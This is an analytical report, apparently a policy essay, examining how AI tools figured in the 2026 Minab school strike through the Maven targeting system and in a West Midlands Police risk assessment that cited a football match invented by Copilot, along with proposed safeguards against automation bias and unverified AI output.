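| The New York Times, March | Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify points of interest |
| Albergotti, March | Maven can suggest possible targets, but AI is used mainly for moving or unidentified ones |
| The Decoder, on earlier reports | Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day |
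| EconoTimes, October, on Bloomberg's reporting | Maven recommended the school site as a target |

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also cites senior US officials as saying that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

Some of this disagreement may be about words. If the naval base had been on the old list for years and Maven moved it up the order for the first day, an official could truthfully deny that Maven selected it, and a reporter could truthfully write that Maven recommended it. Maven's exact role still matters for understanding the school strike. If Maven only displayed an entry that planners had already chosen, it passed on an existing mistake. If it ranked the entry above others, it helped decide which old records commanders would act on that morning, which is the kind of influence Talbert warns about in the triage trap.

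The claim that Maven recommended the site deserves caution because it rests on one secondhand account. EconoTimes also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably right, and it is consistent with CNN's description of senior officers having to approve each target, but it does not show what those officers saw when they approved this one.

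### What changed between March and September

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked into whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. They thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a human mistake common in wartime. Albergotti's sources said much the same a week later.

Bloomberg reported in September that the unreleased Pentagon review also cited staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the report, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. The Central Command team went from ten people to one, which CNN had also reported. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

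The finding about AI is narrower than the newsletter's headline. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, also attributes the over-reliance to only some of the staff there. Neither account reports that Maven identified the school as a base on its own. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

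Palantir's answer may be a fair description of a contract, but it doesn't settle who checks the data, which is what matters to a staff. People who work all day on Maven's single screen may well assume that somebody has checked what appears there. If the vendor leaves the data to the customer, and the customer's staff expect the software to catch bad data, nobody checks it.

The September account, in which staff trusted a machine to give warnings that never came, also seems to contradict the July account, in which commanders ignored a machine's correct warnings. Both could be true, because the warnings came from the target database while the staff wrongly trusted Maven, and different people may have been involved. An analyst who assumed that Maven would catch old records might have passed the site upward without comment, and a commander in a hurry might then have approved it despite the database's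 warning. But the warning would have to have reached the commander, and the published accounts do not describe how it passed from one system to the other.

### Would any system have passed the error on?

There is a good case that AI was incidental. The label went out of date years before Maven became standard equipment. The age of the data was not unusual either. The Decoder reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The United States had made a similar mistake in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting strike killed three people. The New York Times recounts that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

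*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, takes this view, attributing the strike to faulty historical data and a lack of diligence by people, probably made worse by the cuts to civilian-harm staff. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

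Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the imagery could have prevented it. Those checks could have prevented it, but a tool prevents a mistake only if someone has set it to look for that mistake, and nobody seems to have asked Maven to compare its military sites with school websites. Albergotti also describes the changes to the site as "subtle", which seems inaccurate, since they included a sports field and pink walls.

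Those who disagree accept that the bad record was old but ask why nobody caught it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow. It says AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but amplified existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercised judgement. Lawfare similarly argues that AI can magnify old sources of error by increasing the number of targets an operator can engage.

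The reported facts give this argument some support. Erfan, again relaying Bloomberg, says that Maven cut the time staff needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. An officer who spends an hour on a site is more likely to open a recent photograph than one who spends a minute. If the staff could have prepared only half as many targets for the first day, they might also have left out this low-priority naval base until analysts had updated its record, though they might equally have kept it and dropped something else.

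Speed and software are separate causes, though much of the commentary treats them as one. The political order for a large attack at short notice put the staff under pressure. Maven made the order feasible, but commanders chose how much of the time it saved to use for checking. If confirming the current use of a fixed site from a recent image takes ten minutes, a thousand sites would need 167 hours of work, which 21 analysts could do in one eight-hour shift. Real checks may take several times longer, and analysts were dealing with more than a thousand records. Still, the DIA and its sister agency for imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional and functional commands, so it seems more likely that the command did not prioritize the check than that it could not do it.

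On the present evidence, the old database error is the best-supported explanation, because satellite images, named documents showing that the school existed and officials cited in several reports all support it. The evidence for haste is also fairly strong. The evidence that automated curation made the error harder to catch is weaker, since it rests mainly on what some staff reportedly expected of Maven. The officials who gave their view in March were describing preliminary findings, so it does not settle the matter. Later reporting does not overturn that view, but adds reasons why people failed to catch an error they had made themselves.

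### What the unpublished review could settle

According to Cohen, an officer from outside Central Command carried out the review and submitted it in April. Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Cooper said on 19 May the full investigation was "coming to an end". In July, Associated Press (2026) wrote that there was still no final accounting, although the military had had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. A US official told Cohen that the delay was due to further inquiry into failures going back years. The review was still unpublished on 23 October. President Trump has said he doesn't think there can be a conclusive report.

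Cohen also found that the Pentagon had not ordered a standard intelligence review. After a strike, analysts first establish whether it hit its target and what it damaged. In a third stage, usually the DIA's job, they review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to explain what happened and how it affected the mission. That stage had not begun by early July. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. This is partly reasonable, because the DIA had supplied the faulty data and would have been examining its own work, but Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

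They also said Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while the strikes continued. Because of this secrecy, other staffs working from the same database could not learn from the interviews.

The full review, with Maven's logs, could do a good deal to decide between the two readings:

| Question for the review | Would point to an old database error | Would point to speed or automated curation |
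|---|---|---|
| How did the site reach the first day's list? | Planners had scheduled it before Maven ranked anything | Maven moved it up from a longer list |
| Did Maven show the record's age and the prompt to verify? | Yes, in plain view | No, or only after several further steps |
| What did the last reviewers look at, and for how long? | Old files, with ample time to ask for more | A summary or a symbol, for a minute or two |
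| Did anyone skip a check because they thought Maven had done it? | No | Yes |
| How often did staff verify old records in earlier campaigns? | About as rarely as in this one | Much more often |

The second question seems to me the most important for anyone who designs an operational picture.

If Maven copied the record without the warning, it removed a caveat, as a summary does when it drops the word "probably", and the officer who approved the target may never have had a fair chance to doubt it. If the warning was clearly visible, a better display would have changed little, and the fault lies with the commanders and the time they allowed.

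The last question is the hardest to answer because answering it requires records from campaigns that took place before the software logged everything. It matters because staff may have skipped a check at Minab that their predecessors skipped just as often, in which case Maven was incidental to the error. Former officials told O'Connor in November that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. That account is consistent with Maven being either incidental or a contributor, since software can work as designed and still produce lists faster than anyone can check them.

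### One strike and 13,000 targets

Even a complete and honest review would explain how this error happened without showing how often such errors happen. One school among 13,000 targets does not establish an error rate of one in 13,000, because nobody has published a check of the other 12,999.

The errors that become public are also unrepresentative. Minab became known because many children died at a school with a name, a website and grieving parents. If the same database had mislabelled an empty warehouse, perhaps nobody would have complained. Mistakes that people catch in time are even less visible. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe a false report, prepared using AI, that circulated across the US military during the same war. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons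 programme, and the military began making plans in response. This was a different kind of failure from Minab, where the building had once been military. The ship report became public only because sources talked to CNN months later.

The Patriot review came closer to an error rate because the Defense Science Board knew roughly how many friendly flights the batteries could have misread. A similar estimate for the Iran war would require a random sample of the targets struck. Suppose independent analysts established what 300 of them were used for on the day they were struck and found three wrong labels. The estimated error rate would be 1 percent, or about 130 of the 13,000 targets, but with so few errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be between about 30 and 380. To learn whether Maven made any difference, the analysts would need a similar sample from a campaign without it, with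 similar targets and records of a similar age.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Without a sample of labels from before the change, it will be hard to tell how many wrong ones the new checks remove.

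## A police inquiry: the invented football match in a risk assessment

Official documents show in detail how a British police force put a football match that never took place into a risk assessment, whereas the Pentagon has not published its review of the Minab strike. Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, was to play Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel on 6 November 2025, and West Midlands Police recommended barring Maccabi's supporters. Its written case cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, a London club. The reference to this nonexistent match came from a search with Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

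The fullest official account is *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the Home Secretary dated 14 January from Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. It is based on about 200 documents and 20 interviews, and Cooke described its conclusions as preliminary.

British police run large events through three levels of command. A gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders each run one part, such as intelligence. These levels resemble a military commander, a planning staff and its numbered sections. But the police only advised on who could attend. Birmingham City Council was responsible for the decision and relied on a safety advisory group that included councillors and heard from the police and the club.

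### Seven weeks from search to report

The invented match entered the planning early. Guildford (2026), a letter to MPs from Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, gives the dates. On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander received the result by email that day and noted it in the operation's plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented it at the first meeting led by the gold commander.

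At that stage the force still expected to admit away supporters. On 1 October one of its officers spoke by video to Dutch commanders about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. After that conversation and a reading of official Dutch reports, the force changed its position. The silver commander briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October, and Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in the briefing.

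The group's chair then asked for a clearer rationale. The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter that contained false statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October other officers gave a second oral briefing, which did not repeat those statements, and the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets.

The Prime Minister publicly called the decision wrong. The chair asked the police for a written report for a further meeting on 24 October, to support "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The West Ham match appeared in that report, eight days after the group had first advised the ban.

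Cooke's team reviewed recordings of both October briefings and found that the errors new to the written report had not come up in them. Much of the commentary gets the order of events wrong. In an August statement, the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, said the 24 October document had "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". Dame Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee of MPs that examined the case, told the Commons that the police had cited the match as one of the reasons for the ban, according to Hansard (2026).

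AI may still have influenced the first decision. The match had been in the silver commander's plan for a month when the force first briefed the group, and Cooke assumed that the commanders already had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of Bradley's Home Affairs Committee, adds that some of the questionable material in the 10 October letter also came from an AI search. The committee relied on confidential evidence and does not identify the claims.

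### Eight inaccuracies

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, and all but the West Ham match concerned the disorder in Amsterdam or the supporters who travelled there.

| Claim in the report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders said 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 |
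| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The claim merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| About 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
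| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports contain one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The match is the only item that Cooke traces to Copilot. Some of the others look like ordinary mistakes in combining reports. For example, Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but about a match in Paris. The Home Affairs Committee says Guildford later described the figure as a "professional assumption". The gold commander's letter had put the number at 2,000 only two weeks earlier.

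In evidence published by UK Parliament, Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, offered MPs an explanation for the figure of 500–600 fans. Mann had studied the Dutch reports and believed that someone had added together 50 to 70 fans involved in trouble on a city-centre street and about 400 Israelis in a casino, whom a hostile crowd was waiting to ambush. If Mann is right, the figure includes about 400 potential victims among the aggressors. But the two groups total about 470 at most, so his explanation doesn't fully account for the figure.

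The claim also lost a caveat. The October report said the fans were "apparently intentionally" targeting Muslim communities. On 21 November, an assistant chief constable wrote to the committee that the fans had "deliberately targeted" those communities.

Seven of the eight errors made either the disorder or Maccabi's supporters look worse than the evidence did. Carelessness alone would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, had affected both the force's recommendation and how strongly the force argued for it. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part.

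The force also left out evidence of danger to Maccabi's supporters. In early September it had received intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Bradley told the Commons that the police did not pass this on to the advisory group. The group therefore heard too little about this danger, though it heard a good deal about the danger the supporters posed. The omission probably distorted the group's view of the risks more than the invented match did.

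The sentence about West Ham alleged no violence. It was harmful mainly because it gave a false answer to a sensible question, when a real match would have led the planners to real police records. Mann told MPs that Maccabi's last visit had been to Chelsea, with 3,000 supporters. That was in 2015, so the police report would have been ten years old. Newer evidence was available abroad, but Cooke noted that the force had apparently consulted only the Dutch police, and not others who had recently handled Maccabi's European matches.

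### Why nobody caught it

West Midlands Police had seven weeks to catch the error, far longer than the minute or so that Patriot crews had in 2003 to question a label. Bradley pointed out that a phone call to London's Metropolitan Police would have exposed the error.

Cooke found that some of the material in the written report had not gone through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on. But an intelligence manager ran the Copilot search that produced the false match, so sending the claim through an intelligence office would have helped only if someone there had checked it against another source.

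Each repetition also made the claim look better established. By late October it had appeared in an email, a plan and a briefing to senior officers. An officer who remembered hearing it in September could easily have mistaken that memory for confirmation. A brigade might make the same mistake when its own report comes back in a division's summary.

The advisory group was the last check before the council. The Home Affairs Committee found that the group accepted the police recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. By then the police were justifying a position they had already taken. Cooke also noted that unusually many officers, and unusually senior ones, attended the meetings. The force argued so emphatically that the group had "little or no option" but to accept a ban as the only way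 to protect the public.

### Three explanations for one sentence

The government had been asking about the sources since November. In *Policing Minister to CC Craig Guildford*, Jones (2025) thanked the chief constable for a reply of 28 November to an urgent request to clarify where the force's intelligence came from.

On 1 December Guildford told MPs that the West Ham claim was the result of "some social media scraping", according to The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*. An MP asked whether the force had pasted in the result of an AI search, and Guildford said it had not. On 6 January he went further, saying "We do not use AI." He said an officer had found nothing in football intelligence systems and had "basically Googled" earlier matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. If that is accurate, the empty search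 was a warning sign, because police in London would normally have kept some record of a visit by Maccabi's supporters only two years before.

Guildford learned of the Copilot search on 9 January and wrote to the committee three days later. The letter offered a "profound apology" and said the earlier belief had been "honestly held", as quoted in Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*.

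The committee accepted that Guildford, the chief constable, had not meant to mislead it. But it found that people within the force had already disclosed the use of AI by 6 January, five weeks after MPs had asked him about it, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Guildford also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, while another interviewee told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

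Within six weeks, the chief constable had given MPs three different accounts of where one sentence came from. The sentence was false, and nothing in the report showed that it came from a language model and that nobody had checked it, so senior officers had to depend on what colleagues remembered or chose to tell them. The force had this information, since it could date the search and the email to a single day once it looked. If the report had included it, the silver commander would have known in September to check the sentence, and Guildford could have answered the MPs correctly in December.

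Staff may have been less likely to disclose that they had used Copilot because the force was still considering AI tools and had not authorised their use. Neither Cooke nor the committee found that anyone kept quiet for this reason.

The force similarly lost track of what a human source had said. The officer who spoke to the Dutch commanders on 1 October took handwritten notes, turned them into an email eight days later and then disposed of them. Nobody had recorded the call, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. In November The Sunday Times reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's written report. Cooke was not surprised, because the written report combined the Dutch briefing with material from several other sources.

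### What followed

Maccabi did not take up its tickets. In January, Hughes and Lumb reported for BBC News, in *Force to 'work tirelessly' to rebuild trust*, that Guildford had retired and that the acting chief constable, Scott Green, had blocked staff access to Copilot until further notice.

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) presents the Copilot error as a new disclosure, but Cooke had described it in January. The inspectorate's report recommends that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, update its intelligence guidance to cover AI, and that chief constables introduce quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments. It also recommends guidance for safety advisory groups under which members declare their use of AI and always have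 a person verify the output.

Individual blame is still undecided. In August the IOPC announced that Guildford, three officers and a staff member were under investigation, after it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It also says Guildford may have failed to ensure that the written report was properly scrutinised. It stressed that disciplinary proceedings would not necessarily follow.

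### From a police force to a military staff

A military planner could repeat the Copilot error by asking a chatbot when an enemy brigade last crossed a river under fire and pasting the answer into a running estimate. The commander could be reading it on a slide that evening, without the G-2 having seen it. In both the Minab and Birmingham cases, the organisation had no dependable way to connect a claim with the evidence for or against it. An analyst's correct note at Minab never reached the target database, and an incorrect note in Birmingham reached every level of command.

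Military staffs may use different tools, however. The police used a general assistant without authorisation. Many military staffs have approved systems that can search a fixed set of reports, which makes fabrication less likely. These systems could also make queries easier to trace, if they keep logs and someone checks them.

Military staffs would probably find a false claim like this harder to detect. Anyone with a list of past fixtures could see that West Ham had not played Maccabi, and MPs and journalists could question the police in public. A classified estimate has few readers, and most of them work from the same reports. The Dutch police corrected the account of Amsterdam when a newspaper asked them about it, but an enemy who knows that a staff has misread its movements has good reason not to correct the mistake.

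## Safeguards and the evidence for them

West Midlands Police blocked Copilot in response to the invented match. After the Minab strike, Central Command responded instead by expanding the checks its software performs. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike.

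### Changes to Maven after Minab

Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source material to show what civilians are doing around a site. It has also tightened the procedure for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a commander authorises a strike. These changes are relevant to a strike that began with a label about ten years out of date. Open-source material would have included the school's website, and someone could have seen a recent photograph during a refresh.

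Suppose 50 of 1,000 planned targets have the wrong label, and the software flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Analysts then examine 135 records instead of 1,000, and 40 of the flags are right. This saves a great deal of work, but the software misses ten wrong labels. Officers may trust those ten more than they would without the software, because they know it looks for errors. Some Central Command staff reportedly took the lack of a warning as reassurance even before Minab.

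Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst uses it to establish that a building is a school, someone must also change the database entry, or the next headquarters to use the entry will get the old label. Something similar happened at Minab, where the analyst who noticed the change in 2019 recorded it in the wrong place. The restriction makes sense because software that wrote its own conclusions into a database could later read them back as evidence. A safer arrangement would send each flag to the database's owners with a deadline and hold the target until they answered. It is unclear whether Central Command does this.

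Outsiders can't tell how well the new checks work without figures on how many wrong labels they have caught. Earlier experience gives little reason to assume they work well. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis of early experiments with military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI to its targeting, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. But that software was much older, and the timing alone does not show what caused the increase.

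### Standards for intelligence analysts

Some proposed safeguards resemble rules that human analysts already follow. Congress called for common standards in a 2004 law, after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence reissued in 2015, sets out these standards. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations.

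The 2015 edition also assigns percentage ranges to words for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. The machine-written cyber-threat summary that changed "likely" to "very likely" therefore moved the stated probability up one range. A program could catch such a change by comparing the two texts, provided the summary linked to the right passage.

The directive governs analytic products from the intelligence agencies. Red symbols on a map and operations officers' plans are not usually written up as such products, so a headquarters that wants the same discipline in its operational picture probably has to write its own rule.

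### What researchers have tested on people

A source link and a date on every claim would help staff catch fabrications, outdated labels and copies of a single report. An officer who clicked on a symbol would see who made the report, when someone last looked at the site, and whether three apparent sources were the same one. The date has to show when the observation was made, not when the report was last copied. In Birmingham, the silver commander would have known from a note reading "Copilot search, 5 September, unchecked" that the claim still needed checking.

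The evidence for links and labels is mixed. In the German intelligence experiment, participants whose software gave references did better work, though the software's other features may explain that. A clearer display did not make people overseeing AI agents meaningfully more accurate. In CNN's account of Minab, commanders approved target lists despite warnings about the age of the information. Links help people who intend to check a source, but staff still need the time and a reason to check.

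Another safeguard against automation bias is to have people form a view before they see the AI's suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who used a simulated AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so busy officers might look for ways round them.

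In a 2022 experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not lengthen the task. A headquarters that adopted this step might therefore lose little time but reject more good advice.

Talbert proposes a milder version, in which the analyst sees the recommendation at once but sees the software's confidence score only after recording an initial judgement. This might stop a score of 94 percent from determining the analyst's conclusion, but the mammogram study suggests it wouldn't stop the recommendation itself from doing so.

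Exercises with planted errors address the loss of attention that follows a long run of correct output. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial plant using an automated fault-finder. People who had seen the fault-finder fail on rare occasions during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though they still didn't check everything they should have. In *Looks Fine to Me*, attention seemed to drop after just one correct task, rather than a long run. One lesson at the start of a posting is unlikely to be enough. Airports deal with the same problem by regularly inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays their screeners see.

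Exercise controllers could plant errors such as outdated labels, duplicate reports and invented units among realistic records, and count how many the staff found. If the staff found 14 of 20, their catch rate would be 70 percent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 86 percent. The controllers would have to keep the planted records out of live databases, because one bad item can spread far, as the false report about a Chinese ship did.

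Talbert also wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its uncertainty, which is the remedy for the triage trap. A simple rule would require the software to display every explanation it rates as at least 20 percent likely. The commander would then see that the vehicles at the crossing might be a supply column.

Intelligence agencies have long taught a related method, analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst scores each piece of evidence against each explanation. In a 2018 study, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The untrained group's probability judgements were slightly more accurate. Combining several analysts' judgements and correcting them mathematically improved accuracy substantially. The study suggests that showing a staff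 three hypotheses will not by itself make it good at choosing between them. It doesn't refute Talbert's proposal, because it did not involve AI or test what happens when software hides the alternatives.

### Pfaff's three measures of fit

Pfaff divides the proposed test of how well a whole headquarters fits its situation into three measures, each made up of several metrics.

| Measure | What a staff would ask | Metrics |
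|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | Does the picture match the situation, and can people understand it? | Fidelity; efficiency and survivability; scalability and flexibility; anomaly and trend detection; uncertainty representation; intelligibility |
| Inference fit | Are the explanations plausible and useful? | Plausibility; coherence; contextual fit; action-guiding value |
| Output and adaptability fit | Do the decisions turn out well, and does the headquarters learn from them? | Output quality; feedback responsiveness; reassessment capacity |

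A staff could apply representational fit to the river-crossing line, "Enemy company at northern crossing, likely to cross within 24 hours." Efficiency and scalability concern the computer system, so the other four metrics apply to the text.

To check fidelity, an officer compares the line with the original reports. The place is right, but the time of the sighting is missing and "company" is an inference. The word "likely" conveys uncertainty about the crossing, but the commander learns nothing of the fog or the analyst's doubt over whether the drone filmed the same vehicles. The line also omits the odd detail that only some of them were tracked vehicles, which might point to a supply column. To test intelligibility, the chief of staff could ask two officers who had read only the slide what new report would change their minds.

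A better version might read: "About ten vehicles, some tracked, near the northern crossing at 05:40, seen once in fog. Possibly a company preparing to cross. A drone filmed eleven nearby at 05:25, perhaps the same ones." It is about three times as long. A commander has time to read that much about the two or three items that matter most, but probably not about forty.

For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real anomalies that the software finds). The score is twice their product divided by their sum. The detector that catches 90 percent of hostile sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others scores 0.26 where one site in a hundred is hostile and 0.77 where one in ten is. Two headquarters therefore can't compare their scores without knowing the base rates.

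The other measures depend more on opinion. To score plausibility, staff list the rival explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening, and rate how well each one explains the evidence. A similar method did not help the analysts in Mandel's study. Action-guiding value depends on how much risk the commander will accept, which Pfaff concedes may make it subjective. To score adaptability, staff would rescore everything in each cycle and watch the trend.

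Pfaff reports no trial of the metrics and sets no pass mark. The standard is a "good-enough fit", meaning a better fit than any competitor has, but a staff would rarely know how well the enemy's headquarters was working. The metrics seem most useful to me as questions for reviewing a summary. Before anyone used them to score a whole headquarters, they would need testing, starting with whether two teams of assessors give the same marks.

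### Approval, certification and incident reports

Talbert further proposes that the person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the attack, and that whoever authorises it should first state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. Talbert also proposes that the software make challenging a target as easy as approving it, because people will tend to approve if questioning takes five clicks and approval takes one.

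The one-sentence rule would expose an officer who had no reason. It would have been less useful at Minab, where an officer could truthfully have answered that the official database listed the site as part of a naval base. A better question would be when someone last confirmed what the building was for. Talbert admits that these checks take people and time, and that staff may come to treat them as a formality.

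CSET's recommendations extend beyond individual decisions to how units adopt decision-support systems. Commanders would set when, where and in what circumstances staff may use a system. Operators would train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam. Units would go through a continuous cycle of certification and share performance figures with data scientists and testers.

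Maven's growth makes this harder and more urgent. The number of users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, as Harper reports, so by September about half had been using it for less than nine months. Units would also have to recertify whenever a new language model replaced the old one.

A certificate could also do harm if it told officers only that a system had passed, because the West Point cadets gave more weight to advisers described as well tested, even though the advice was no better. A useful certificate would give results, such as how many planted errors the unit caught and how many correct reports it wrongly rejected.

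CSET's last two recommendations are that each unit have a "responsible AI officer" and that this officer document software flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. If one brigade discovered that the software misidentified a type of vehicle in snow, others could learn of it before winter. The officer would sometimes have to report mistakes by colleagues and superiors, so it would help if they could do so outside the unit's chain of command. The officer would also need to check a random sample of records to find errors that nobody had noticed.

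In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause could have stopped other strikes based on equally old records. But the rule would also give an enemy a reason to fabricate civilian deaths, so it would need a standard of evidence for triggering a pause.

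Talbert and CSET recommend safeguards, but neither presents an experiment in which those safeguards reduced errors. The comparison with accident reporting is encouraging, but a wrong label is much easier to overlook than a crashed aircraft.

### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), would not require any of this for Maven. It assigns responsibilities for developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. The Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A program that ranks targets for a person to approve does not fire weapons, so it fits none of these categories.

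Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the policy leaves out software that already shapes decisions to kill. The policy assumes that a person who gives the final approval has exercised judgement, but the software may have narrowed the choice beforehand. Witnesses also warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

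Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support systems. One named person would be accountable for each engagement that involved AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the systems would keep logs and readable records of the model's reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they do weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would instead treat the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

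A rule that required extra review only for "AI-generated" targets might not cover the Minab base if planners had put it on a list years earlier and Maven only displayed it. A rule that applied to every target shown in the system, or to every record above a certain age, would be harder to avoid.

The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The criticisms above concern the 2023 text, and a rewrite could widen the policy or weaken it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the order alongside a Pentagon policy that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration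 wants to undermine safety protocols and human input.

### What checking costs

Commanders have good reason to resist checks that slow them down. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an Air Force general as saying that, during the Iran war, AI cut the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers about 170 kilometres in 20 minutes. If an analyst holds back a warning about a missile battery ahead until it is confirmed, the crew could be killed.

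A check is worthwhile when *p* × *c* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance that the information is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check will catch the error, *H* is the harm from acting on wrong information, and *D* is the harm from the delay. This leaves out the harm from rejecting correct information. If 5 percent of records are wrong and a check catches 80 percent of those, *H* has to be more than 25 times *D*. It probably isn't for the missile warning, since a false alarm causes a detour and a late warning may lead to the loss of the aircraft. For a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years, a mistake can kill a hundred children, while the delay usually does little harm.

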